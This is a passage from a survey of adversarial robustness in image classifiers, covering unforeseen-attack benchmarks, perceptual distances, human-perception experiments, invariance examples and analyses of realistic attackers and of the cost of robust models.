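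An attacker who mixes methods is a more serious problem, for example by using half the budget on a rotation and half on L∞ noise. Networks trained on both were 83.8% accurate on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had to pick one. Their accuracy fell to 62.6% and 56.0% when the attacker could mix the two. Mixing L∞ with L1 made much less difference, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

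### Attacks the defender has not seen

Real defenders don't know in advance which attacks they will face. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that defenders may not use in training. One adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction to cause an error. The others add fog, add a striped texture called Gabor noise, bend the picture, alter the numbers in its compressed JPEG file, or change its pixels within an L1 limit.

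The score compares a network's accuracy under each attack, averaged over six strengths, with the best accuracy that training on that attack achieves. A network that matches this best accuracy scores 100. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network with ordinary training scored 14.0. L∞ training with a budget of only 1/255 raised the score to 30.7, while accuracy on unattacked images fell slightly, from 86.7% to 86.2%.

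The score peaked at 42.3 with a budget of 4/255, the customary one for ImageNet. At 32/255 it fell to 31.8, even though the network's score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so someone who tested only under L∞ would have preferred the worse network.

L2 training did better, with a top score of 50.7, and improved results on every attack except fog. Training on L2 and L∞ together reached 50.9 but took twice the computation. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attack, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. This somewhat supports Goodfellow's hope for indirect methods, though adversarial training still raised scores more.

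Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark around eight attacks, in a version also titled *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It reports plain accuracy on the full ImageNet at a fixed strength for each attack. These are the results for three ResNet-50 networks:

| Attack | Ordinary | L∞-trained (8/255) | L2-trained (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
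| Elastic (bending the picture) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel (blocky areas) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Unmodified pictures | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

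Norm-ball training helped against all eight attacks, but only slightly against Gabor noise and coloured polygons, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its higher average here comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.4% for L∞ and 10.2% for L2.

Some networks without adversarial training did better than either. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, averaged 27.7%, the highest in the comparison. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2%, although an L∞ attack at 4/255 fooled it every time. Adversarial training can still help a modern design. A ConvNeXt-base network trained against L∞ attacks averaged 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size.

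On CIFAR-10, adding the augmentation method PixMix to L∞ training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%. A method that learns to generate training noise for several norms reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best single-norm network, but elsewhere in their paper they list single-norm networks at 41.5% and 45.8%, so the gain may be closer to five points.

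A network that scores better against optimised snow does not necessarily classify images better in real snow. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary corruptions, such as blur, tracks accuracy on random versions of their attacks, while the optimised versions behave more like norm-ball attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point to earlier studies of ordinary corruptions in which no classifier did best on every kind.

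These benchmarks have not displaced the single ball. The RobustBench records that still stood in 2026 are for L∞ at one fixed budget.

### Training against a learned distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the norm with something closer to how different two pictures look. Their distance, LPIPS, passes both pictures through a neural network, rescales the responses of its layers into one long list φ for each picture, and takes the L2 distance between the lists. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) then trains on the worst picture x′ it can find with

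$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

This threat model still uses a ball of fixed radius, but it measures distance between a network's responses to two images instead of between their pixels. Bending a picture slightly changes many pixels by a large amount but may change the responses much less. Experiments with human judges are needed to test how well such distances match what people see.

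They tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks, none of which PAT trains on: L∞, L2, JPEG, a spatial attack called StAdv and a colour attack called ReColorAdv. StAdv shifts each pixel slightly in a smooth pattern, which bends the picture. ReColorAdv passes every colour through one function, so all pixels of a given shade change in the same way. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks. By this measure, the L∞-trained network was 0.5% accurate, the L2-trained one 12.3%, and the PAT network 32.5%.

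Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they ran PAT on their own benchmark with 100 classes. Its accuracy under attack averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's average to 29.5%. Classifiers are also highly vulnerable to attacks within the learned ball. One that Laidlaw and colleagues designed cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

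### Why only part of the robustness carries over

A linear model shows how training for robustness in one norm ball can increase, reduce or not affect robustness in another. Goodfellow's group calculated that an L∞ attacker can shift the model's output by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An L1 attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on one input feature, so the limit is ε times the largest absolute weight.

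A set of 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, adds up to about 31, and L∞ training has to reduce that sum. Halving every weight would also halve the damage an L1 attacker can do. But training could instead put all the weight on ten inputs, at 0.5 each. The sum would then fall to 5, about a sixth of its original value, while the largest weight would be 50 times larger, and so would the damage from an L1 attack.

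The MNIST network's thresholds have a similar effect. Photographs contain too many intermediate shades for thresholding to work, so training on them probably has to make the network less sensitive more generally. This would explain why robustness from L∞ training carried over to L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

When a model becomes less sensitive to an attack, the attack must be stronger to fool it. The model then scores higher on a benchmark that fixes the attack's strength, but an attacker without that limit can use a stronger attack. Kang and colleagues found this when they warped images to fool a network trained against L2 attacks. The network held up well against slight warping, and they would have counted it as robust if they had not tried stronger warping.

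The same network can look partly robust or defenceless, depending on how its accuracy is scored. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.0% accuracy over the eight unforeseen attacks, but an attacker who can choose among them can use coloured polygons to reduce its accuracy to 0.7% or less.

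## Experiments with human judgement

MNIST contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in L2. Goodfellow compared them with a 4 and a noisy copy of the same 4, in which every pixel had moved at random by up to 0.3. People can still read the noisy copy, but it lies 4.8 from the original, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noise is also large enough to turn some 4s into 9s. L∞ puts the two changes in the opposite order. The noise measures 0.3, and the closest digits of different classes are 0.76 apart. (Goodfellow left out the 1s, because many of them look like 7s.)

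| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 becomes a 9 (closest pair in L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 becomes a 9 (closest pair in L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 gains random noise of up to 0.3 | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| A white stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, moves sideways by one pixel | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

The last row is calculated from 20 pixels turning black and 20 turning white. Few people would notice the shift, yet in L2 it is more than twice as large as the change from a 4 to a 9. The figures are even larger for photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 pictures after a slight rotation and shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. *Is current research on adversarial robustness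 addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the converse point that erasing a few important edges can change what people see even though the change is small in the norm.

The digit comparison supports Goodfellow's preference for L∞, though he conceded that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples. But the comparison covers only random noise and digits in the dataset. An attacker can draw digits that nobody has collected and arrange changes of 0.3 into strokes. The image halfway between the closest 4 and 9 is only 0.38 from each of them in L∞.

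### How people label nearby pictures

Sharif's group tested whether pictures that are close in a norm look alike to people. Each of their 399 participants labelled 25 pictures of one kind: unaltered, altered to fool one of Mądry's networks, or altered to fool both the network and people. For MNIST, a team member hand-edited about 35 pixels in each picture meant to fool people. For CIFAR-10, the group used an attack that searched within a fixed limit and favoured pictures with a low score on SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

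| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On MNIST, people were nearly as confident about the hand-altered digits as about the originals, so they evidently saw the altered images as different digits. On CIFAR-10, their confidence fell from above 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, and many of them probably couldn't tell what the picture showed, rather than seeing a different object.

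The CIFAR-10 limits were also large. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took it from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, which had used rescaled images, and chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no published one. They acknowledge that people might still classify images correctly after smaller changes. Bartoldson's group later found that people misclassified some images even at 8/255.

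Other experiments asked people how visible a change is. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five altered versions that looked closest to an original. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the L1 norm's. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected ratings of how faithful adversarial images look and reported that Lp norms do not correlate with human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) looked at the point where people just begin to notice a difference. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances inside neural networks all failed to match it, though the rarely used L3 norm came closest.

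Laidlaw and colleagues got a better result for LPIPS, the learned distance behind perceptual adversarial training. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each, and the AlexNet-based version of LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how perceptible people found the changes. The two findings are compatible because a distance can rank attacks well by visibility and still fail to predict when a person will first notice a change in a particular picture.

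### Changes that alter the correct label

In an invariance example, the correct label changes but the model's answer stays the same, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Like the thresholds in Mądry's MNIST network, this step undoes most L∞ perturbations below 0.5. But a stroke added in a grey of 0.49 can make a person read a different digit, while the rest of the classifier receives the same black-and-white picture as before.

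Their attack on real defences works without consulting any model:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits of other classes, and find the result that is closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Under L0, group the pixels where the two differ strongly into clusters, and copy over only the clusters that are needed to make a convincing 3. Under L∞, move every pixel towards the 3 by at most the budget.
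4. Ask people what the new picture shows.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the study, which had 40 human judges. The L0 attack changed 26 pixels on average, and the judges' most common answer differed from the original label on 55 of 100 digits. Under L∞ it differed on 21 digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues count only 48 digits under L0 and 14 under L∞ at 0.3 when at least 70% of the judges must agree on the new label. The 2020 paper also applies the 70% rule to the figure of 55, but its three outcomes then add up to 107 digits out of 100. Editing by hand worked much better at the 0.4 budget. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by up to that amount per pixel, and at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

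The researchers then showed the successful examples to several networks and counted how often each one gave the same label as the judges.

| Network | L0 | L∞ of 0.3 | L∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against L∞ attacks (0.3) | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against L2 attacks (2) | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS (compares black-and-white digits with a generative model of each class) | 47% | 0% | 8% |
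| Sparse Fourier defence against L0 attacks | 38% | 19% | 27% |

Every network agreed with the judges on 99% of unmodified digits. Some of the changes exceed the budget a defence was built for, so a low score does not always contradict the defence's robustness claim. Binary-ABS, however, clearly fell short of its claim. Its reported robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.4 was 60%, yet it agreed with people on only 8% of the examples within that budget.

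The gap between defended and undefended networks is less certain than it looks in the table. The middle column is based on only 21 pictures, so 33% is seven pictures. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 examples but on none of the L∞ examples, where it did no better than the defended networks.

Certified networks make the same error. One had a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the dataset's label to every picture within an L∞ distance of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 automatically made examples within that distance and found that it gave the original label to 96% but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the handmade examples it agreed with them on 12%. A network that always kept the original label would get the same two agreement scores, because the judges' labels differed from the original on 37% of the automatic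 examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it covers some pictures whose correct label has changed.

### Why training on a larger ball makes it worse

Adversarial training gives each perturbed picture the label of the original. Suppose the nearest picture that people read as a different digit is at distance ε* from the original. If the ball's radius ε is smaller than ε*, all these labels are correct. If ε is larger, the network may have to train on a 3 that has turned into a 5 but is still labelled "3", and the loss then penalises the correct answer. The better the training works, the more reliably the network makes this mistake, and a larger ε brings more such pictures into the ball.

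Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on invariance examples fell as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Very few images change their true label within such a small ball, so wrong training labels can hardly be the whole cause. The networks had presumably learned to ignore faint marks in general. This would also explain why a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on examples at 0.3 and above, even though robustness to ordinary attacks hardly extends past the training budget.

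Shrinking the ball does not solve the problem, because no single radius can include a harmless change while excluding a smaller one that changes the label. In Goodfellow's comparison, an L2 ball must have a radius below 2.83 to exclude the 9, so it also excludes the noise at 4.8 that leaves the digit readable. A network trained on the smaller ball may still fail on that noise.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute a network's ability to be so insensitive and still score well on the test set to how clean MNIST is. Its digits are centred and straightened, so the ambiguous cases in between are missing, and crude clues work well. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to predict an 8 and survives L∞ noise of 0.4. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, large budgets became harder to learn and the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained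 at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

Photographs have the same problem in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, which changed the image by 19 in L2. Random noise of the same L2 size was invisible. They also cite an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. At the time, networks for photographs weren't robust enough for anyone to measure the effect as on MNIST, but some groups were already trying to train CIFAR-10 networks to resist perturbations of 32/255.

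### Perturbations that sway people

The label-preservation assumption relies on human vision as a standard, which is less secure than assumed if perturbations made for a network can also mislead people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations designed to fool ten networks at once. They added a first layer to each network that blurs the edges of the picture, as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

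The perturbations changed pixel values by 32/255, which was visible but generally left the class clear to anyone with time to look. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size in every norm but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane, and they chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time.

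Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that the error rate was on average between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. They also found that people with unlimited time still misjudged 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so the perturbations may work partly by hiding important details.

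Their main experiments therefore had no time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16 out of 255. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the experiment whose two versions were aimed at different wrong classes, people shown perturbations of 2/255 picked the version aimed at the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations picked that version 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with ε but stayed small. When participants were asked to name a picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

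When the researchers altered one version of an image towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", people's choices depended on whether the question asked for the more cat-like or the more truck-like picture, so people can't simply have been choosing the clearer image.

Researchers disagree about how closely human and network classifications of adversarial images match. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could work out the labels that machines had given to such images, including digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement was weak, depended on which images and answer options the researchers chose, and fell almost to chance when these were controlled. People seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. This objection has less force against the side-by-side tests,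 because both versions come from the same photograph. But those tests also force a choice, and people might never notice any trace of "cat" in a picture unless asked to look for it.

Much larger effects appear when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people ImageNet pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They allowed perturbations of up to 30 in L2, a size at which random noise does not affect people's answers. A perturbation of 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20 brightness steps.

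Perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those made with a network trained against L2 attacks of size 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category to the same L2 distance had no effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. People needed roughly twice the perturbation that a second robust network did for the same disruption.

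Random noise was thus as misleading a test of people as it was of networks in Szegedy's first experiments. But the budget of 30 is ten times the one used in training, so the result doesn't show that labels change inside the smaller balls that defenders usually train on.

It is also debatable whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled anyone. If the correct label is whatever people say, a picture that 90% of them have stopped calling a dog is no longer a picture of a dog. A network that still labels it a dog would then be wrong, and the perturbed picture would be an invariance example. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the correct label from viewers who had unlimited time. Showing that those viewers could be fooled too would require another way to determine the correct label.

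These experiments therefore show that the word "imperceptible" covers several distinct properties. A change of 32/255 is visible but usually preserves the label, while a change of 2/255 is very hard to see but still shifts people's choices slightly. Reusing the original picture's label for the altered one requires only that the correct label stay the same. Testing whether an alteration is hidden from a human inspector requires a different task, in which people try to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. Sharif and colleagues note that their labelling task did not measure this.

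### Alternatives to a single radius

One remedy is to give each picture its own budget. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, which is a reason not to use one budget for all the data. But Sharif and colleagues point out that setting the budgets would require either a reliable automatic method, which nobody had, or human judgement for every picture.

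SSIM has the same two faults as the norm it would replace. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36, out of a maximum of 1, between an image of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. Two portraits with different faces scored 0.95, while a portrait and its own noisy copy scored 0.87. Combining measures does not necessarily help. Requiring a change to pass every test excludes still more harmless changes, and accepting a change that passes any one test admits still more harmful ones.

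Learned distances such as LPIPS match human judgement better than norms do, but they are also neural networks, and attackers can fool them. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used images with two distorted versions each, where human judges had agreed unanimously on which version was closer to the original. Barely visible perturbations could reverse the distances' ranking of the two versions.

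Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, every picture with the same correct label as a picture x would be closer to x than any picture with a different label. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every other picture by its nearest example. Any practical replacement for the norm therefore has to be an approximation.

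Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose one that depends on both the picture and the direction of the change. They call it projected displacement. For a picture x, they take 50 training pictures x̃ from each of the other classes and score a perturbation by how far it moves towards any of them:

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}.$$

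The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in the direction of x̃. If a picture of a truck is at distance 100 from a picture of a frog, a perturbation of length 40 straight towards the truck scores at least 40/50 = 0.8. A perturbation of the same length that moves towards none of the stored pictures scores 0. Random noise scores low because very little of it points towards any particular stored picture.

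They tested projected displacement on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. Many corruptions that leave the object recognisable are as large in L∞ as the difference between photographs of two classes, so no L∞ budget could separate these corruptions from changes of class. Projected displacement could separate most of them, about as well as DreamSim, a distance learned from human judgements of similarity. Projected displacement needs no such judgements, and attackers can easily keep a perturbation within its limits.

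The exact version of the measure assumes that someone already knows the correct label of every possible picture. The practical version relies on the stored pictures, and Muthukumar and colleagues describe their number and the factor of one half as heuristic choices. The measure still depends on L2 distance, because with that factor a limit of 1 allows exactly the pictures that are closer in L2 to x than to any stored picture of another class.

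In their test, every label-changing perturbation replaced one whole photograph with another. The measure can miss smaller edits. A perturbation cannot move a picture farther in any direction than the perturbation's own length. The pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19 from the goldfinch picture, could therefore score above 1 only if a stored picture of another class lay within 38. Photographs are usually much farther apart than that, so the measure would probably count the pineapple as a safe change.

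Muthukumar and colleagues also re-scored published ImageNet defences at 16/255, allowing only perturbations that were small by both L∞ and the new measure. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. They take this as a sign that the new rule excludes unsafe changes. But they ran AutoAttack under L∞ and then moved the finished perturbations inside the new limit. Shirian's group found that trimming L1 perturbations after the search, instead of during it, could make an attack far weaker, so part of the rise in accuracy may come from a weaker attack.

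## Attack scenarios and observed attackers

A perturbation's visibility matters for security only if the attacker has to hide it. Someone who uploads a pirated film doesn't mind if viewers notice that the picture is cropped. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for real systems that somebody would want to attack, and compared the inputs those attackers could send with those the norm ball allows.

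### Five kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in the inputs they can choose from. Some have to alter a particular input, while others can start from any input they like.

| What the attacker may send | Starting point | Limit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It still shows the same content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
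| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It seems genuine to a person | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The viewers in the boxing example want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a thick border or a recording of someone's television screen. Pirates already use such tricks. A person who posts intimate pictures of an ex-partner can also alter them only so far, because the pictures harm the victim only if people can recognise them.

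The guards in the face-recognition example don't know the banned faces, but they would stop anyone who hides their face. A banned group can send any member in any disguise that leaves the face looking mostly uncovered, so there is no original picture that gives a meaningful distance to the disguise.

Gilmer and colleagues report that they were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They accept that a less visible change can help, since the attacker can deny it more easily or keep using it for longer. But blocking only invisible changes doesn't stop an attacker, who can still try visible ones.

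This finding comes from a search by five researchers, who acknowledge that a suitable case may still be found. It counts against perturbation budgets meant to keep changes invisible, but not against Goodfellow's use of the norm ball to give nearby inputs the same label as the original.

### Easier ways to cause the same error

Defence papers often motivate their work with the example of an attacker altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign classifier by putting stickers on real signs. The stickers were easy to see, so the attack fits the norm-ball threat model only under the L0 norm and with a fairly large budget.

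Designing such stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on the model in the car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Car makers have to plan for fallen and missing signs anyway, and for pedestrians with road signs printed on their T-shirts.

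Stickers do have an advantage over knocking the sign down, because a few stickers might stay up for months, while a fallen sign is obvious to human drivers and somebody will soon put it back. But this matters only to someone who wants cars to crash, and Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial reason to want that.

Other popular attack scenarios fail because a person checks the model's answer. Researchers have designed patterned glasses that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, but a guard at the door may compare the wearer with the photograph the system brings up. A realistic mask would fool both the system and the guard. A driver who alters a number plate so that a speed camera misreads it may only trigger a human review, whereas a spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs also defeats the reviewer. If a machine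 reads a cheque as a larger sum than the one written on it, the bank has an obvious reason to reverse the payment.

### Sending unmodified inputs

Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test-set attack, which involves no perturbation. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model misclassifies one. This works on every defence they surveyed, because none had an error rate of zero.

Many defences make models easier to fool with randomly chosen pictures. An attacker who sends random CIFAR-10 pictures needs about 200 tries on average to fool the best ordinary model, but only about 16 to fool the network that holds the RobustBench record at 8/255.

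People carried out something like this attack on Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. They posted examples on Twitter of things the app mistook for hot dogs, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They don't seem to have needed any knowledge of the model.

The attack suits someone who will accept any error on any input. A spammer nearly fits this description, since one advertisement can take thousands of forms. A person who wants to post one particular photograph gets a single try with the unaltered file, and has to change it if the filter blocks it. The model's ordinary error rate matters less to that attacker than how easily a change to the photograph can cause an error.

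Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and his dissent has its own section in the paper. He argues that a random test set doesn't represent the conditions in which people use a model, and that the number of errors usually doesn't matter. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and effective against other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered picture for each original. These pictures take up no volume in the input space, yet nearly every one fools an undefended network.

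Goodfellow's co-authors hold that a model with more errors should only be easier to attack. That would follow if attackers searched at random, but attackers who use gradients don't. Goodfellow himself advises estimating how often attackers will be present. He thinks it is too optimistic to assume they never are and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

### When a less accurate model pays

Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. An ordinary model has accuracy A₀ on normal inputs and R₀ on attacked ones, and a robust model has A₁ and R₁. The two models make equally many mistakes when

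$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{R_1-R_0}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary accuracy that the robust model loses, and the denominator is the accuracy it gains under attack.

Gilmer and colleagues take their example from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains a network to give a picture and its perturbed copy similar raw scores. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. Accuracy on unmodified pictures fell slightly, to 72%. According to Gilmer and colleagues' plot, the ALP network is the better choice if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks of this kind. Given the 27.2-point gain under attack, that threshold corresponds to a loss of about two points on unmodified pictures.

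The threshold is reliable only if the measured robustness is accurate. In the month that Gilmer's paper appeared, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the published ALP network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. The network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, slightly below the figure for the undefended network under the weaker attack. That left no gain under attack, so no value of p could justify the loss of ordinary accuracy. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their figures came from other models, which they had not released.

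The RobustBench records have held up better, so they are a fairer test. If an undefended network fails under every attack, the formula gives a threshold of about 7% for the CIFAR-10 record holder, about 5% for the vision transformer that came close to the record, and between 9% and 16% for the best ImageNet models.

These thresholds change a great deal if either of two assumptions is wrong:

- Every mistake costs the same. If a successful attack costs the defender 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the 7% threshold falls to about one input in 1,300.
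- Every attacker stays inside the ball. If only one attack in ten does, and the robust model is no better than the ordinary one against the rest, the threshold rises from 7% to about 44%.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) use a simpler version for businesses. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the robust model is equally accurate with and without an attack. If costs are equal, the robust model is the better choice when it loses less than p × A₀ in accuracy, where p is the share of inputs attacked and A₀ is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

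This is generous to the robust model. The CIFAR-10 record holder's accuracy falls by 18 points under attack, and it has given up far more than 0.95 points on ordinary pictures. Raff and colleagues also count the extra cost of training, and they advise most companies against building robust models unless a fraudster's success would cost far more than misclassifying an honest customer. This can happen in lending, because a lender can take a borrower who defaults to court, while a criminal may have moved the money abroad.

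### Other reasons to study the worst case

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying adversarial examples, and stopping an attacker is only one of them.

Another reason to test a system against an attacker is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, that is good evidence that chance is unlikely to do so either. But attackers still succeed on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures against the best defence, and their success is little guide to how often chance would cause the same errors, since random noise usually misses them. Tests inside a pixel ball also leave out much of what happens to a camera by chance, such as fog or a knock that tilts it.

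The remaining reason to study small perturbations is to compare machines with people. A network can match human accuracy on ordinary photographs and still do no better than guessing on slightly perturbed ones, which suggests that it works very differently from human vision. This is interesting even if no attacker exists. But the comparison is fair only if people would still give the original label, and they sometimes don't when the perturbation size is 8/255.

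### Whether security has to start with the ball

Carlini and colleagues argue that norm-ball research is worthwhile partly because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

This argument is valid whenever the attacker's options include the whole ball, because a model that makes a mistake somewhere in a set also makes one in every larger set containing it. The argument applies to a filter for banned images, since a person who uploads a digital picture can change any pixel by any amount. If the filter fails on perturbations of size 4/255, it can't be secure against everything the uploader might do.

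Many attackers can't produce every input in the ball. In the 2013 experiment on PDF malware, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. A sticker on a sign doesn't change the sky behind it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes a similar problem for systems that detect intruders from network traffic. The numbers these systems examine are strongly correlated and tightly constrained. An attack could raise the packet count while lowering the byte count, which may not match any traffic a computer could send. If a model's only errors in the ball are on inputs the attacker can't produce, the model fails the norm-ball test but is still safe from that attacker.

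An attacker may also be unable to find a perturbation that causes an error, even when one exists. Someone who doesn't have the model and loses their account after three blocked uploads can't run PGD, and may never find the perturbation that would have worked. The defence may then be good enough, even though the model is insecure in principle.

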